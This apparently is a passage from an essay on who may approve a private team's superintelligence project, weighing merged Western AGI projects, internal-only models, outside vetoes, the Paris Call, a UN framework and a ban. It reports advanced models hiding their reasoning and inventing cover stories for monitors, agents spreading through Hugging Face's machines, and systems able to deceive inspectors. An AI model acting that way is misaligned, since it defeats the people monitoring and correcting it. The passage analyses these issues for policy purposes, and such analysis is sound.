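Nobody could get eight billion people to agree unanimously, so a more realistic standard is to require approval of the risk from institutions that the affected people can influence. A national government meets this standard for its own citizens, but the danger extends beyond its borders. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the countries at the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados,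 said that small states often have no chance to give their view on the rules that affect them.

### What a small group does better

Keeping such a project small has good practical benefits, including fewer leaks. Suppose one person in 200 leaks something important in a given year. A team of thirty can expect about one leak every seven years, while a team of 3,000 can expect fifteen a year. The difference matters a great deal when a short conversation can give a rival part of what it needs to build its own system.

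A small group can also decide quickly. A committee of governments would hardly have had time to agree on a response while OpenAI's agents were spreading through Hugging Face's machines. Based on the 2013 race model, having fewer projects should also usually reduce the pressure to cut corners.

A small team can act quickly, but speed is mostly an advantage when someone needs to stop the system. Starting it, giving it a new task or acting on its major advice can nearly always wait. A project could therefore let any one person shut the system down at once while requiring many people, including outsiders, to approve anything that increases its influence. The team could then still react quickly without making the largest decisions alone.

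The team is also less able than it seems to provide the benefit of fewer racing projects, because starting a private project in secret adds a competitor. A government that merged all its country's laboratories would reduce the number of competitors.

### One merged project or several

The closest policy debate is about whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a tentative analysis by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, finds it very unclear whether merging would be good overall. Its best guess is that merging would be bad overall because it would concentrate power.

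A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the single project might still compete. It would also end some useful competition. Rival companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and have a reason to build safer products if customers can tell which products are safer. Governments might be able to limit harmful competition through regulation instead of merging the companies.

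Combining all the West's chips in a single project might give the United States a longer lead over China, which it could use to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the American system, or blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, its leaders would find it politically difficult to pause when a pause was most useful.

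Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and closer access to the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might face heavier attacks before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than the separate projects would have been combined, it might also have more people and buildings to protect. Governments could instead require strong security at several companies and help to provide it.

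Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its abuses, and its closer ties to the government would leave fewer independent centres of power. People elsewhere would probably get less use of advanced AI too, because a monopoly wouldn't have to sell its best systems to compete for customers. These changes would make each step in Davidson and colleagues' account of a coup easier, particularly hiding a secret loyalty.

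The government could place some checks on the single project, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbidding the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. But a government can reverse these policies, whereas a company facing competitors has to keep selling to survive. Forethought asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and had seen no plan that came close to answering this.

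Merging the projects could make disaster more or less likely, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that with several projects there is a 20% chance that somebody loses control of a system and, if nobody does, a 3% chance that someone uses AI to seize power. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.97, or about 78%. If merging cuts the first risk to 12% but raises the second to 15%, the chance of avoiding both falls to about 75%. If well-designed checks limit the second risk to 8% after merging, the chance is about 81%. Nobody can estimate these risks to within a few percentage points, so the analysis understandably ends in a guess.

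The plan's team compares badly with both options. It would concentrate power at least as much as a merged project would, and no legislature or court could question it. Because the team is secret and private, every other project would keep running, so the plan would lack most of the benefit that a merger offers in return for concentrating power.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

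The leading AI companies faced a version of this question in late 2026. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of November 24. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be made public safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Some think the control problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

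They are concerned partly because the models have become hard to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers used to rely on a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current methods would then stop working.

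OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that the company might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

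Anthropic's first point seems right. The models behind the Hugging Face attack were unreleased, so withholding them from customers did not prevent it. Keeping a model internal is also much less strict than keeping it off the network. A company that doesn't release a model can still connect it to thousands of its own computers and let it write software, run experiments and help train its successor.

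There is still a serious case for holding models back. It stops criminals from using them directly, and it prevents a release that the company could never reverse if it published the weights. Companies could also sell some of the benefits without selling the model. Mills describes how the strongest AI could stay inside the top companies while outsiders get access through products for business, science and mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anybody can use the theorem.

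Using a model only internally leaves fewer people in control of it. When a company sells a model, customers discover its faults, outside researchers test it, competitors measure themselves against it, and governments can see roughly what AI can do. If the company stops selling its best model, none of these people can observe or use it any longer, and the gap between what the company and everyone else can do grows with each new version. Davidson and colleagues worry about this kind of exclusive access, which a company could acquire for safety reasons without anyone wanting power.

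Power may also become concentrated in fewer people inside the company. Employees can restrain their leaders by objecting, resigning or talking to journalists, as some did with Mills. Several of them thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profit over safety. If only a few people had access to the strongest model and it did most of the research, executives would need other employees less and could more easily ignore them. The company might then gradually come to be run by the kind of small, closed team that the plan creates deliberately.

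### Who could say no

A remedy for all this has to give somebody outside the power to stop the team, but people with a veto will sometimes block good proposals too. Suppose each outside body, independently of the others, has a 50% chance of blocking a harmful proposal and a 10% chance of blocking a good one.

| Bodies that must approve | Harmful proposals that get through | Good proposals that get through |
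|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

For a superintelligence, it might be worth losing a quarter of the good proposals to stop seven out of eight harmful ones. The loss matters more if the team is in a race, since an outside rival won't wait for approval.

The mildest remedy is outside inspection, like the evaluators that Anthropic has planned to place inside the company. Inspectors who can only write reports can't stop the project themselves, but their reports may enable a government or a board to stop it. Inspectors who could order a halt would directly address the danger of shared mistakes and make abuse harder to hide. The main objection is that inspectors depend on the project for what they see. A team could show them a well-run site while doing its most dangerous work elsewhere, and a hostile system could deceive them just as it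 might deceive its keepers. They also can't inspect a project they don't know about.

Several governments and companies took a step towards inspection on November 9, 2026, when they signed the Paris Call, a declaration organised by French president Emmanuel Macron. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) opens by stating that no single country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks, which comes close to rejecting the sixth premise. The list of signatories is still growing. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted six countries and ten companies the next day, and two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 from AI companies.

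The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains some useful commitments. Developers promise to have ways of shutting their models down, including during training and internal use, so the promise would still apply if a company stopped releasing its models. Governments promise confidential channels for employees who want to report serious risks without losing their jobs. All the signatories support independent evaluation in general terms, but the developers' specific promise applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a good deal to their own judgement.

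The declaration by itself therefore gives no outsider a veto. Its signatories accept oversight by national authorities, and such an authority could have a veto if its country's law allowed it to halt a project. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the text lacks enforcement power. The declaration also sets no common limits on risk. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

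Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept these principles before they can sell in a country's market. Mottley wants buyers to have a "kill switch", so that her government could cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency. Both ideas would give a government real power over a company that needs customers, but neither would work well against a company that kept its strongest model to itself. Barbados couldn't use a kill switch on a contained system, because the system wouldn't be in use there. A state could refuse to buy the system's products and still suffer the consequences if the team lost control.

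On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from states to a small number of companies and people. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

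Of the proposals made in 2026, this one best answers the objection about consent, because it would give every country at least a voice. Nobody has written the rules that would determine whether any country gets a veto. The main objection to the proposal is that the countries with the most advanced AI can ignore it. US president Donald Trump played down the risk in September, according to the headline of CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that he then had some technology executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to get the framework written.

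Governments could instead build the system together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects work, much of it unfinished, on whether such a project would be desirable and what form would be best. Member governments could veto decisions about training, access and use, and each would have its own experts on site. A contained system might suit this arrangement well, since several governments could each hold a key to the barrier and none could use the system's answers without the others knowing.

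The objection is that a multinational project still concentrates power, only in a larger group. If voting rights follow money, the biggest funder might be able to outvote the rest. If every member has a veto, the project might be unable to act in a crisis, or members might secretly keep projects of their own in case the joint one failed. Countries left out would have the same reason to fear it as to fear a single nation's project. It would also probably leak more, because its staff would be larger than the plan's team and would report to different governments.

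A legal ban on superintelligence would go further than any of these, because it would stop the few from taking the risk at all. In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The two conditions would in effect give both scientists and the public a veto, which addresses the objections about mistakes and consent. A ban would also make recklessness less rewarding, provided that governments caught violators.

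That condition is the main weakness. A ban would first stop open, law-abiding developers, whom inspectors can already watch. A secret group would then face less competition, and the smaller its project, the harder it would be to find. Each year of delay would also harm people now dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. The plan's team would have to decide whether the ban applied to it. If its members believed that their caution made them an exception, they would be the kind of group that the ban most needed to catch.
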